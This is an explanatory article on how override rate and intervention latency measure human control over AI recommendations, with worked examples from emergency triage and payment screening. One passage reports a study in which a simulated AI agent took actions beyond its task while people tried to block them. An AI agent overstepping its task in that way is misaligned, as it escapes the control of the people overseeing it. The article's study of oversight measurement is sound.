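# Override rate and intervention latency as measures of human control over AI recommendations

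## What do override rate and intervention latency measure?

Many organisations let an AI system recommend a decision and leave a person to make it. Override rate and intervention latency describe how that person responds to the recommendation. An override is a human decision to reject, change or reverse what an AI system recommended or did. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations the person had the chance to override. Intervention latency is the time from the AI's recommendation to the person's confirmation or override. A system can log both automatically, and organisations often offer them as evidence that a human is in control. The strength of that evidence depends on what happens between the recommendation and the person's response.

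### One triage decision

Triage means sorting patients by urgency when they arrive at an emergency department. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three American emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. Levin works for Danaher Diagnostics and the paper is mostly about hospital finances, but it explains the tool in enough detail to follow a patient through its use.

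Suppose a man of sixty comes in with chest pain. The nurse records his age and sex, how he arrived, his vital signs, his complaint and his active medical problems. Machine-learning models then estimate how likely he is to die in hospital or need intensive care, to need emergency surgery, and to need admission. The software converts these probabilities into a recommended level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, in this example level 3, and shows it on the nurse's screen within seconds, with reasons in ordinary language.

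Intervention latency is the time from this point until the nurse confirms her choice, whether or not she accepts the recommendation. She may accept level 3, or she may think the man looks worse than his numbers and enter level 2, which is an override. An override adds one to both the override count and the recommendation count, while an acceptance adds one only to the recommendation count. On a five-level scale, rejecting the recommendation means changing it to another level, because the patient needs some level. In other settings, changing and rejecting are different actions. For example, a doctor can edit one sentence of a drafted report or discard the whole draft.

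The choice matters because the level determines what happens to him next. High-urgency patients get immediate evaluation, low-urgency patients often go to a fast track, and patients in the middle typically wait longer. If level 3 is wrong and the nurse accepts it, he sits in the waiting room. Somebody can still reassess him there, so the intervention window (the time in which someone can still prevent or reverse the effect) stays open for a while after the nurse accepts the level. It closes once the delay has harmed him irreversibly, and the log doesn't record when that happens.

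Latency is also hard to interpret because much of a nurse's assessment may come before the recommendation appears. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports that triage nurses have about 3 to 5 minutes to take in a patient's complaint, vital signs and history. A nurse who has already examined the patient and settled on level 3 can have good reason to confirm the recommendation in two seconds, but the log entry would be identical for a nurse who had barely looked at him.

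*Mobile Decision Support Tool for Emergency Departments and Mass Casualty Incidents (EDIT)* describes an older triage system in which the nurse agrees or disagrees with the recommendation and gives a reason when she disagrees. The system therefore collects reasons for overrides but not for acceptances. Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing, which could by itself lower the override rate.

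### Approving, watching and reviewing

The triage nurse approves each recommendation before it takes effect. Human oversight can take other forms, and override rate and intervention latency mean something different in each. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk at a 2025 Schloss Dagstuhl seminar in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg set out the main forms of oversight. A person may approve the AI's output ("human in the loop"), monitor the system, able to step in if needed ("human on the loop"), or examine an output afterwards, when somebody contests it.

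Override rate and intervention latency work best when a person must approve each recommendation before it takes effect, because every recommendation then ends in a recorded choice that can be counted and timed.

When a person's role is to watch a system, it is unclear what to count. One working group at Dagstuhl considered a remote supervisor who is responsible for a fleet of autonomous vehicles but does not watch them continuously. The vehicles escalate critical situations to the supervisor and make time-critical decisions themselves. If every steering decision counts as a recommendation, the override rate is practically zero and uninformative. If only escalated situations count, the sample depends on what the vehicles escalate, and it leaves out any hazard they fail to detect. Latency is also affected, because it is measured from the alert and the mistake may have happened earlier.

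When review happens after the fact, intervention latency grows to days or weeks, and by then an override may correct the record without helping the patient. But such review can find faults that no single case shows. Unfair treatment of one group of patients, for example, may be visible only across many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the framework that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, separates real-time oversight of single outputs from two slower layers. In systemic oversight, a developer might watch for a decline in the model's performance over many cases and retrain it. In compliance oversight, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to order the retraining. People in these layers can exercise a good deal of control over an AI system without overriding any recommendation, so a count of bedside overrides doesn't include their work.

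Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, match oversight to risk, with real-time oversight for high-risk uses, regular review for medium-risk uses, and records for tracing decisions later for low-risk uses. This is a sensible default, though one person often does several of these jobs. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated result and also reports the pattern of errors to the people who maintain the system.

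### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

The triage nurse may accept level 3 simply because it is on the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older definition, in which people use the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The paper notes that the bias is most likely with systems that work well. If the recommendation is nearly always right, it is rational to focus on other things, and when nothing bad follows for some time, this habit becomes what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". The extreme form is rubber-stamping, which means approving recommendations without examining them at all.

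A long latency does not rule this out. Sterz and colleagues also discuss anchoring, using the example of a judge who sees a high score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The judge then pays more attention to the facts that fit the score. Such a judge may study the file for an hour, which would look like excellent oversight if measured by latency, and still reach the conclusion the score suggested.

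The opposite error is to ignore good advice. Sterz and colleagues trace it to too little trust in the system or too much confidence in one's own ability. A nurse who moves a true level 3 up to level 2 puts that patient ahead of people who may need the bed more. This error raises the override rate just as overriding a wrong recommendation does. Two nurses could each override one recommendation in ten, even if one overrides only wrong recommendations and the other only correct ones. To tell them apart, somebody has to find out which recommendations were wrong, then compute the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations the person overrides) and the false override rate (the share of correct recommendations the person overrides).

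### What control takes besides a button

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they identify four conditions a person needs to meet to achieve it. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation, including which interventions exist and what they would do. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out, which a severely sleep-deprived person may lack. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk and giving other people's interests their due weight.

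In their Dagstuhl talk, Langer and Sterz restate these as three: control and power over the system, access to the relevant facts, and fitting intentions. The seminar report's summary again lists four. The count matters little, but self-control is worth treating separately when the job involves long shifts watching a system that rarely fails.

Causal power requires that an overseer's actions take effect, so a control on the screen is not enough. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to do something, for example because a stop button is broken or the workplace disregards the overseer's actions by default. Liu and Xu similarly require that when a physician disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion, the revised result actually takes effect. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm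 without giving them the means to prevent it.

An override in the log is decent evidence that the nurse has causal power, provided the log also records that the patient then moved up the queue. A lack of overrides is evidence of very little, because it is equally consistent with a flawless tool, an inattentive nurse and a button that doesn't work. Latency adds evidence once the auditor knows the intervention window. If people regularly take longer than the window allows, they lack causal power in practice. Sterz and colleagues mention the extreme case of an override option that exists for only a split second, so that the person may not manage to use it.

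Latency can show that a reviewer lacked epistemic access to a case, but not that she had it. If she approves a forty-page file in three seconds and had not seen it before, she did not read it. If she takes twenty minutes, she may have read it or she may have been doing something else. A very short latency can also occur with good oversight. Sterz and colleagues imagine an overseer who hits the stop button by reflex when a factory robot is milliseconds away from injuring a worker. They count this as a real, self-controlled decision, and there seems to be no reason to want it slower.

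Override rate and intervention latency provide even weaker evidence about self-control. If both fall towards the end of a night shift, the cause may be fatigue, but it may also be a run of easy patients.

Neither figure measures intentions, so both can be badly misleading, as examples in Sterz and colleagues show. Some people override outputs to feel needed. Others let a doubtful output stand because they would have to file a report if they overrode it, and they fear having no good explanation. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could override the high rankings of applicants of colour, and an auditor who saw only the override rate might mistake this person for an unusually engaged reviewer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops with prospective users and on theories of work design, acknowledges that designers may be unable to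 stop people with bad intentions, though more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately use vague words like "sufficient" and "fitting" in the conditions, because a triage desk and a factory floor need different amounts of power and knowledge. That seems right, but one can object that it leaves the conditions too vague to check. Someone still has to decide how much is enough at a particular desk, and the override rate can't be used to decide this. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, override rate and intervention latency describe behaviour that may or may not reduce harm.

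### Lee's framework and the idea of safe levers

In March 2026, Min Hun Lee, a researcher at Singapore Management University, made a more systematic attempt to place override rate and intervention latency among other measures. In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) argues that evaluators should ask whether a team of humans and AI is ready to work together, instead of mostly asking how accurate the model is. Lee sorts the measures into four families and uses clinical triage as one example.

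| Family | Question | Examples of measures | In triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What happened? | Accuracy of the final decision, against the human alone and the AI alone | Whether the final decision is right |
| Reliance and interaction | How did people use the AI? | Acceptance of wrong advice; override frequency and timing | How often clinicians accept or override |
| Safety and harm | What went wrong? | Correct first judgements that became wrong after the AI's advice; near-misses | Harmful deference to a wrong recommendation |
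| Learning and readiness | What changed over time? | Match between confidence and correctness; transfer to a new model version | How reliance shifts over repeated cases |

The framework is a proposal that has yet to be validated. The paper collects measures from earlier research but reports no trial of the framework as a whole. Lee calls it "a starting point rather than a finalized standard" and asks for validation in each domain. An organisation that reports all four families of measures gives a fairly detailed description of its human-AI team, but no one has shown that the framework predicts safety.

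Override frequency and timing belong to the framework's reliance family, and interpreting them requires other data. For each case, Lee wants the person's judgement before seeing the AI's output, the AI's recommendation, the final decision, the correct answer and the timestamps. At least two of these are hard to get in triage. If the recommended level appears before the nurse has entered her own, there is no independent first judgement to show whether the tool changed her mind. The correct answer also comes late, since the man with chest pain may not reach intensive care until the next day. Where correct answers are slow or expensive to obtain, Lee suggests checking a sample or using substitutes such as disagreements between human and AI. Sampling is better here because an override rate already counts disagreements, so they cannot show whether the overrides were right.

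Lee interprets intervention latency as a sign that people are hesitating and contesting the recommendation, and lists remedies for when it looks bad. A "pause-and-check" step for risky cases would lengthen latency, while a simpler path to override or escalation should shorten it. Both may be good ideas, but the framework sets no thresholds for when latency is too long or too short, so an organisation has to know what is wrong before it can use latency to choose a remedy.

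When the override rate or timing is poor, Lee recommends, among other things, "safe levers", which are controls that let a user change the AI's behaviour within limits, for instance by editing a rule or a threshold. They come with a preview of the change's effect, a rollback option that returns the system to its earlier state, and an audit trail that records the edits.

A safe lever can therefore change more recommendations than an override, which changes only one. If the nurses at our triage desk kept moving patients with chest pain from level 3 to level 2, a senior nurse could use a safe lever to lower the probability of intensive care at which the tool recommends level 2. She would first see which of last month's patients the new threshold would have moved, and she could restore the old one if the front of the queue filled up with people who could have waited. The override rate for chest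 pain would probably fall after such a change, although the nurses would have gained control. A mistaken threshold is also riskier than a mistaken override, because it affects every patient who arrives until someone notices, rather than one patient and perhaps those behind him in the queue.

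## How is an override rate computed, and what can it show?

An override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of opportunities to override, and the hard part is deciding what counts as each. In an invented month at the triage desk, the tool produces 1,000 recommendations. Nurses look at 800 of them and enter a different level in 60 cases. For the other 200 patients, nurses enter a level without looking at the recommendation, and 50 of these levels happen to differ from the tool's. Doctors later change the level of 40 patients for whom a nurse had accepted the recommendation.

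If the hospital divides the 60 changes by all 1,000 recommendations, the override rate is 6%. Leaving out the unread recommendations raises the rate to 7.5%, and adding the doctors' 40 changes raises it to 12.5%. If the hospital then puts the unread recommendations back in and also counts the 50 mismatches as overrides, the rate is 15%. All four calculations are arithmetically correct, so a published override rate means little without the counting rules.

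### Choosing what to count

A nurse who never saw a recommendation made no decision about it, so the 50 mismatches aren't overrides as defined here. At this desk, it makes sense to leave all 200 unread recommendations out of the calculation and report their number separately. But some systems act unless somebody objects. For those systems, unread recommendations belong in the denominator, because the person had the chance to stop the action and didn't look, which is the failure an auditor wants to find.

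The doctors' 40 changes are harder to classify. Some corrected a wrong level. Others were made because the patient got worse in the waiting room, and level 3 may have been right when the tool recommended it. Other interventions are not logged as overrides at all. A nurse can walk a worrying patient over to a doctor without changing the level, or raise the pain score until the tool recommends level 2, which the log then shows as an acceptance. *Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) lists a broader measure, the percentage of decisions where human input is decisive. In principle it would include both workarounds, but someone would have to watch the desk to count them.

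An override rate also needs a rule for counting partial edits. If a doctor fixes a comma, software that compares the drafted report with the signed version will register a change, although nobody would call it an override. Deleting the "no" from "no fracture" is an equally small edit that reverses the finding. A reasonable rule is to count edits that could change what happens to the patient, but somebody has to read the edits to apply it.

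When the recommendation is a number, researchers can instead measure how much a person's answer shifts. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "weight of advice", which is how far people move from their own first answer towards the AI's. A doctor who had 10 mg in mind, sees a recommendation of 20 mg and prescribes 14 mg has moved four tenths of the way, so the weight is 0.4. A log that compares only the 14 mg with the 20 mg would show an override, even though the AI influenced her.

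Some researchers use a much narrower denominator. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases where the person's own first answer differed from the AI's, because agreement doesn't clearly show that anyone relied on the system. Suppose the nurses had written down their own level first, had disagreed with the tool in 100 of the 800 cases, and had kept their own level in 60 of those. They would have overridden the tool in 60% of disagreements, but the same 60 overrides are only 7.5% of all 800 recommendations, the rate computed earlier.

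Researchers compute even standard measures, such as the "switch fraction", over different sets of decisions. *Knowing About Knowing* defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which people adopt the AI's advice, which would be 40% here. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines it as the percentage of all decisions that people change after seeing the advice, which would be 5%.

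An organisation has to choose whether to average over cases or over reviewers. Suppose one nurse handles 900 recommendations and overrides 9 of them (1%), while a colleague handles 100 and overrides 30 (30%). The rate over all cases is 3.9%, and the average of the two nurses' rates is 15.5%. Readers can't tell from either figure that a nurse who almost never overrides a recommendation handles 90% of the cases. It is better to publish each reviewer's rate along with the kind of cases they get, since the colleague's higher rate may only reflect more difficult patients.

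### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose everyone agrees on the counting rules. Ana and Ben review the same 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrides 100 of the 1,000.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Overrides of correct recommendations | 10 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
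| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| False override rate | 1.1% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 20 | 180 |

Without any review, there would have been 100 wrong decisions. Ana misses 10 of these errors and creates 10 new ones by reversing correct recommendations, so 20 decisions are wrong after her review. Ben misses 90 and creates 90, so 180 are wrong after his.

Ben is as accurate as someone who overrides one in ten recommendations at random. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the expected accuracy of a reviewer who cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones: the share she accepts times the AI's accuracy, plus the share she overrides times the AI's error rate. For Ben this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The paper also shows that such a reviewer can't be expected to outperform an AI that is right more than half the time.

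The override rate is a weighted average of the two rates in the table. If *e* is the AI's error rate, then

*override rate = e × catch rate + (1 − e) × false override rate*

With *e* at 10%, the false override rate has nine times the weight of the catch rate in the override rate, and the catch rate counts for even less as the AI improves. If a training course raised Ben's catch rate by 20 points, his override rate would rise by only 2 points, and a slight fall in his false override rate could cancel that rise.

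The error counts in the table depend on the decision having only two options. On the five-level triage scale, Ana might correctly reject a level 3 and enter level 1 for a patient who should be level 2. She has caught the error, but the decision is still wrong, so more than 20 errors could remain.

### What the bare rate still proves

A hospital that knows only its override rate *r* and the tool's error rate *e* can still draw some conclusions. Let *x* be the share of all cases that are caught errors. A caught error is both an error and an override, so *x* can't be larger than *e* or larger than *r*. There is also a lower limit. If *e* and *r* add up to more than 1, the errors and the overrides must overlap by at least the excess, because together they can't cover more than all the cases. If they add up to 1 or less, they needn't overlap at all. Therefore

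*max(0, e + r − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(e, r)*

Dividing by the tool's error rate, *e*, gives the limits on the catch rate. Suppose nurses override 3% of recommendations and the tool is wrong in 10% of cases. At most 3% of cases can be caught errors, so the catch rate is at most 30%, even if every override was right. Without checking any cases, the hospital can work out that at least 70 of every 100 errors got through.

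The lower limit is rarely useful. If 10% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, a reviewer would have to override more than 90% of all recommendations before the rate alone showed that she had caught an error.

An override rate above the AI's error rate proves that some overrides were mistaken. If reviewers override 30% of recommendations and only 10% are wrong, at least 200 overrides in every 1,000 cases reverse correct recommendations. The false override rate, which is the share of correct recommendations that are overridden, is then at least 22%. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the corresponding limits on accuracy for yes-or-no decisions. A reviewer who overrides more than twice as often as the AI errs will do worse than the AI alone, and one who overrides less often does better only if more than half of the overrides are right. The override rate can therefore prove that oversight is faulty,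 but almost never that it works.

This calculation depends on knowing *e*, the tool's error rate, which may come from a vendor's tests on other patients. An override rate of 3% caps the catch rate at 60% if the tool's true error rate at this desk is 5%, and at 20% if it is 15%. If the true error rate is 2%, there is no cap, and the nurses may be catching every error.

Breaking the override rate down by reviewer can lower the cap on the catch rate. Suppose the tool is wrong in 10% of cases for both the nurse with 9 overrides in 900 cases and her colleague with 30 in 100. Their combined override rate of 3.9% allows a catch rate of up to 39%. But the first nurse can have caught at most 9 of the tool's 90 errors in her cases, and her colleague at most all 10 in hers. Together they can have caught at most 19 of the 100 errors, so the cap is 19%.

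A low catch rate isn't always a reason to override more. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which don't. If all the errors are random and the AI is more accurate than the person on average, the best override rate is zero. But a person who accepts every recommendation does nothing for safety, so it would be odd to cite her as a safeguard.

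If the hospital also knows how many final decisions were wrong, it can calculate the share of caught errors exactly for yes-or-no decisions, instead of only setting limits on it. The share is half of (*e* + *r* − final error rate). Schoeffer and colleagues use the same relationships to reanalyse earlier experiments. In a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, the AI was wrong in 32.6% of cases, participants who saw static explanations overrode 14.1% of its recommendations, and 38.5% of final decisions were wrong. Caught errors therefore made up 4.1% of cases and false overrides 10.0%. That gives a catch rate of about 13% and a false override rate of about 15%, so these participants were slightly more likely to override the AI when it was right than when it was wrong.

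In another experiment, participants without explanations overrode 40.4% of recommendations from an AI that was wrong in 42.9% of cases. They overrode half of its wrong recommendations and a third of its correct ones. Because the AI was so inaccurate, even these overrides slightly reduced the error rate, to 40.5% of final decisions.

A margin that small can also be due to luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who accepts 7 of 10 recommendations at random, from an AI that is right in 7 of the 10, has an 18.3% chance of beating it. If the AI is 60% accurate over 100 recommendations and the reviewer accepts 95 of them at random, the chance is about 31%. A small pilot in which the human-AI team beats the AI is therefore weak evidence that the humans are contributing anything.

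### Measures of reliance

Lee's framework restates the catch rate and the false override rate in terms of reliance, with formulas in an appendix. "Accept-on-wrong" is the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts, or 100% minus the catch rate. The "reliance slope" is the acceptance rate for correct recommendations minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, which equals the catch rate minus the false override rate. Ana's slope is 89 points and Ben's is zero. In the Liu experiment, the slope was about −2 points.

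The slope alone isn't enough to compare reviewers, although Lee treats a higher slope as better calibration. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors and never overrides a correct recommendation has a slope of 40 points, and so does one who catches 90% of errors but overrides half of the correct recommendations. If 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations are wrong, the first reviewer ends up with 60 wrong decisions and the second with 460.

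Lee's "changed-to-wrong" measure is the share of all cases in which a person's first judgement was right but their final decision, after seeing the AI's output, was wrong. Ben accepted 90 wrong recommendations. He may have had the right answer at first in 90 of the 100 cases where the AI was wrong and abandoned it in 80, or he may have had it in only 12 and abandoned it in 2. His catch rate is 10% either way, but changed-to-wrong is 8% of all cases in the first scenario and 0.2% in the second. A different interface might help if Ben is giving up right answers, but if he rarely had them to begin with, he needs to get better at the job or somebody else should do it.

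Schemmer and colleagues built their measures around this distinction. The person decides, sees the AI's advice and decides again. Each of the three answers (first decision, advice, final decision) can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. They drop the four in which the advice matches the first decision, because it is impossible to tell there whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. The remaining cases give two figures:

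- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept the right answer.

The Ben who started with 90 right answers has a relative self-reliance of 11%, and the Ben who started with 12 has 83%.

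These figures are good for diagnosing why people fail, but they shouldn't replace the catch rate. If a nurse and the tool both wrongly choose level 3, the case is excluded from both of Schemmer's figures, but the patient still waits too long. Raees and Papangelis report that about 10 of their 22 studies follow what they call the traditional view, which treats such a case as over-reliance, while another 10 follow Schemmer's view, which doesn't count it.

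Asking for a first decision also changes the task, because people may anchor on their first guess, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out. In their reanalysis of a 2022 experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, people who decided first followed the AI less often and were less accurate than people who saw the advice from the start. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 asked for a first decision and 20 relied on novices, so a hospital's nurses might not score similarly.

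Reporting the two figures separately reveals trade-offs that a single figure would hide. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people were more likely to accept correct advice when explanations gave examples than when they listed the features behind a prediction. But people who saw examples were also worse at sticking to their own right answers than people who got no explanation. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports the opposite trade-off in an image classification task with 126 participants, where explanations shown alongside confidence scores improved self-reliance but reduced the uptake of correct advice. Whether either change is an improvement depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

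### Telling errors apart and being ready to override

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, and it gives a more general account of these trade-offs. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. The signal is a wrong recommendation, and the response is an override.

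Suppose each recommendation leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt. Wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap, since some wrong recommendations look fine and some correct ones look odd. The reviewer overrides when her doubt passes a threshold. Her sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Her criterion is the position of the threshold, or in other words how ready she is to override. In the simplest version, where doubt follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups,

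*d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)*

where *z* converts a rate into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Ana's *d′* is about 3.6 and Ben's is zero.

Two nurses who are equally good at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones can have very different override rates. Suppose both have a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.5 and the tool is wrong in 10% of cases. One nurse sets a high threshold for overriding, so she overrides only 2% of correct recommendations and catches 29% of the errors. The other sets a low threshold, so she overrides 16% of correct recommendations and catches 69% of the errors. Their overall override rates are about 5% and 21%.

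In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the cautious nurse would leave 89 wrong decisions (71 missed errors and 18 false overrides) and the eager nurse 175 (31 and 144). The cautious nurse does better if all mistakes are equally harmful, but the eager nurse does better if a missed error is more than about three times as harmful as a false override. At a triage desk, a missed error can mean an untreated heart attack, while a false override usually means a longer wait for another patient, so there is a decent argument for the eager nurse's 21% override rate. A hospital therefore has to decide how much harm each kind of mistake does before it can set a target override rate.

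This also helps interpret experiments where an intervention seems to improve reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because their effect on how often people followed the AI was not measurably different for correct and incorrect advice. People may have become more willing to accept the AI's advice in general, which raises the share of appropriate responses whenever the AI is usually right.

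*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy and agreement with the AI can hide such shifts in the threshold, and that designers should measure the threshold directly. Sensitivity can also change, so *d′* is not a fixed trait of the reviewer. In two online experiments reported in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, people checked information that an AI had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and the way the screen presented the material during the task affected how well they detected errors.

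### Finding out which recommendations were wrong

Every measure in the last three sections except the bare override rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. An auditor can establish this by planting errors, having experts review the cases again, or waiting for the outcome.

A seeded case is a deliberately wrong recommendation placed among real ones to test whether the reviewer notices. The auditor knows the right answer, so the catch rate on seeded cases is easy to compute, but it may differ from the catch rate on real errors. Planted errors can be more obvious than the tool's own, which inflates the catch rate, and if they are frequent, reviewers become more watchful than usual. Reviewers who know about the test may also start overriding anything odd, so the auditor should check how often they override recommendations known to be correct.

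A precise estimate requires many seeded errors. If a nurse catches 30 of 50, her catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 72%. Seeding errors in a live department can also endanger patients. If the nurse accepts a planted level 5 for a man with a heart attack, the software has to correct the level before he is sent to the fast track. The hospital can avoid this risk by running the test on old cases instead.

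In a second review, experts judge real cases again, and they should do so without seeing the tool's recommendation or the nurse's decision. Otherwise they may defer to the same wrong level and record it as correct. To give a catch rate, the review has to include acceptances as well as overrides, because the missed errors are among the acceptances. Reviewing only the overrides means fewer cases, but it shows only how many overrides were justified.

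Suppose nurses override 50 of 1,000 recommendations, and experts find that 40 of those 50 recommendations were wrong, so 80% of the overrides were justified. The experts then check a random tenth of the 950 accepted recommendations and find that 6 of the 95 were wrong. This suggests that the nurses missed about 60 errors and caught 40, a catch rate of about 40%. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 6 missed errors, and the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%.

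An override can change what happens next, so later outcomes can mislead an auditor even though they seem more objective than expert opinion. If the nurse moves the man with chest pain from level 3 to level 2, early treatment may keep him out of intensive care. An auditor who looks only at the outcome would then see a patient who never needed intensive care, conclude that level 3 was right, and record the nurse's good decision as a false override. In other settings, the outcome can't be observed at all. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

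Sometimes people also disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that selects candidates for job interviews, whose provider sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as its standard of fairness. It is unclear whether the employer's overseer has to accept that standard. If she applies a stricter one, her override counts as a catch by her own standard and as a false override by the provider's. The paper concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove that automation bias has occurred. That seems too pessimistic for audits, because auditors look for a pattern across many cases and can seed errors that nobody would dispute. But a catch rate from such a test is weak evidence of how overseers handle disputed cases, which may matter most in hiring.

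## How is intervention latency measured, and how fast is fast enough?

The catch rate counts a correct override as a success even if it comes too late, so an organisation also needs to know how long its people take to intervene and how much time they have. Software measures intervention latency by subtracting one timestamp from another, and the result depends heavily on which two timestamps it uses.

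### The parts of a response

A hypothetical bank uses an AI tool to screen payments. When the tool recommends releasing a payment, a clerk has 60 seconds to block it. After that the money leaves, and the bank probably won't get it back. If the payment is fraudulent, the clerk has to notice it, understand what is wrong, decide to block it and press the button. The payment system then has to stop the transfer.

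| Part | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The recommendation appears | The clerk opens the payment |
| Understanding | The clerk opens the payment | She opens the last piece of evidence she uses |
| Deciding | She opens the last piece of evidence | She opens the menu with the block button |
| Acting | She opens the menu | She confirms the block |
| System's time to stop | She confirms the block | The transfer actually stops |

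Measuring the five parts requires a log with all six of these timestamps. Even then, the point where understanding ends and deciding begins is a guess, because the clerk may decide while she is still reading. Most logs can only give the combined time for the two.

Intervention latency ends when the clerk confirms the block, so it leaves out the time the system takes to stop. The bank has to add that time before comparing the total with the 60 seconds. In some industries, stopping time is the longest part of the total. A chapter from the National Academies Press explains that in power stations and chemical plants, many minutes or hours may pass after a control action before most of the response is complete.

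Measuring the parts of intervention latency separately is useful because they have different remedies. A louder alert helps a clerk who notices a payment too late, but not one who sees it immediately and then spends 40 seconds looking for the button.

### Time on screen

Latency should be measured from the moment the intervention window opens. Suppose a clerk has 60 seconds to block a payment, but it waits in a queue for 40 seconds before her screen displays it. If she blocks it 15 seconds later, a log that starts at the display gives a latency of 15 seconds, even though 55 seconds of the window have passed.

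People can also start thinking about a decision before the timing starts. Research on automated driving has had to deal with this problem when measuring how quickly drivers take back control of the car. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, excluded experiments in which drivers got two cues at different moments. In one of these, drivers could see the obstacle three seconds before the take-over request, so it was unclear which cue they had responded to. The same problem arises when a triage nurse examines a patient before the recommendation appears, but a hospital can't exclude such cases from its records.

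Time on screen also includes time when a clerk has a payment open but is on the phone. Software can subtract the time when the window was in the background or the mouse was still, but a clerk may also be reading while the mouse is still.

Latency is even more misleading when a reviewer approves recommendations in batches. Suppose 60 recommendations arrive at 9:00 in a department with no 60-second limit, and a reviewer approves all of them between 10:00 and 10:01. Each approval has a latency of about an hour, which looks careful, but the reviewer spent only about a second on each. An auditor would find this only by checking the time between approvals.

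Longer review isn't necessarily better, even when people spend all of that time working. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated AI agent (a system that takes actions through tools) through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who had to approve all 18 actions spent 142 seconds in total, about 8 seconds per action, and blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. Another group decided only 10 of the actions, because a model approved the rest. They spent about 12 seconds on each but blocked slightly fewer of the actions that went too far, 53.9%. The extra time may reflect harder decisions, since seven of the ten actions they reviewed went beyond the task.

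### Slow cases and missing cases

Organisations tend to report median latency, the time that half of the cases fall below. The median describes a typical case reasonably well, but the harm comes from the slow cases.

Response times usually have a long right tail, because nobody can respond in less than zero seconds but some people take several times longer than usual. A common model is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Its two parameters are the median time and the standard deviation of the logarithm, which describes the spread.

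Suppose the clerks' median latency for blocking a payment is 30 seconds and the log standard deviation is 1. About two thirds of their times then fall between 11 and 82 seconds, and one in twenty is longer than 155 seconds. At another branch, the median is also 30 seconds but the log standard deviation is 0.5. The first branch exceeds a 60-second window in 24% of cases and the second in 8%. The first branch's mean is 49 seconds, which is also within the window, so neither the median nor the mean shows how often its clerks are late. A report should therefore include the share of cases that exceed the window, or at least the 90th and 95th percentiles.

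Some cases have no intervention time, and leaving them out makes a team look faster than it is. Suppose the bank gives ten clerks a two-minute test on a copy of the system. Each sees one fraudulent payment that the tool has cleared. Six clerks block it, after 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 50 seconds. The other four do nothing before the test ends.

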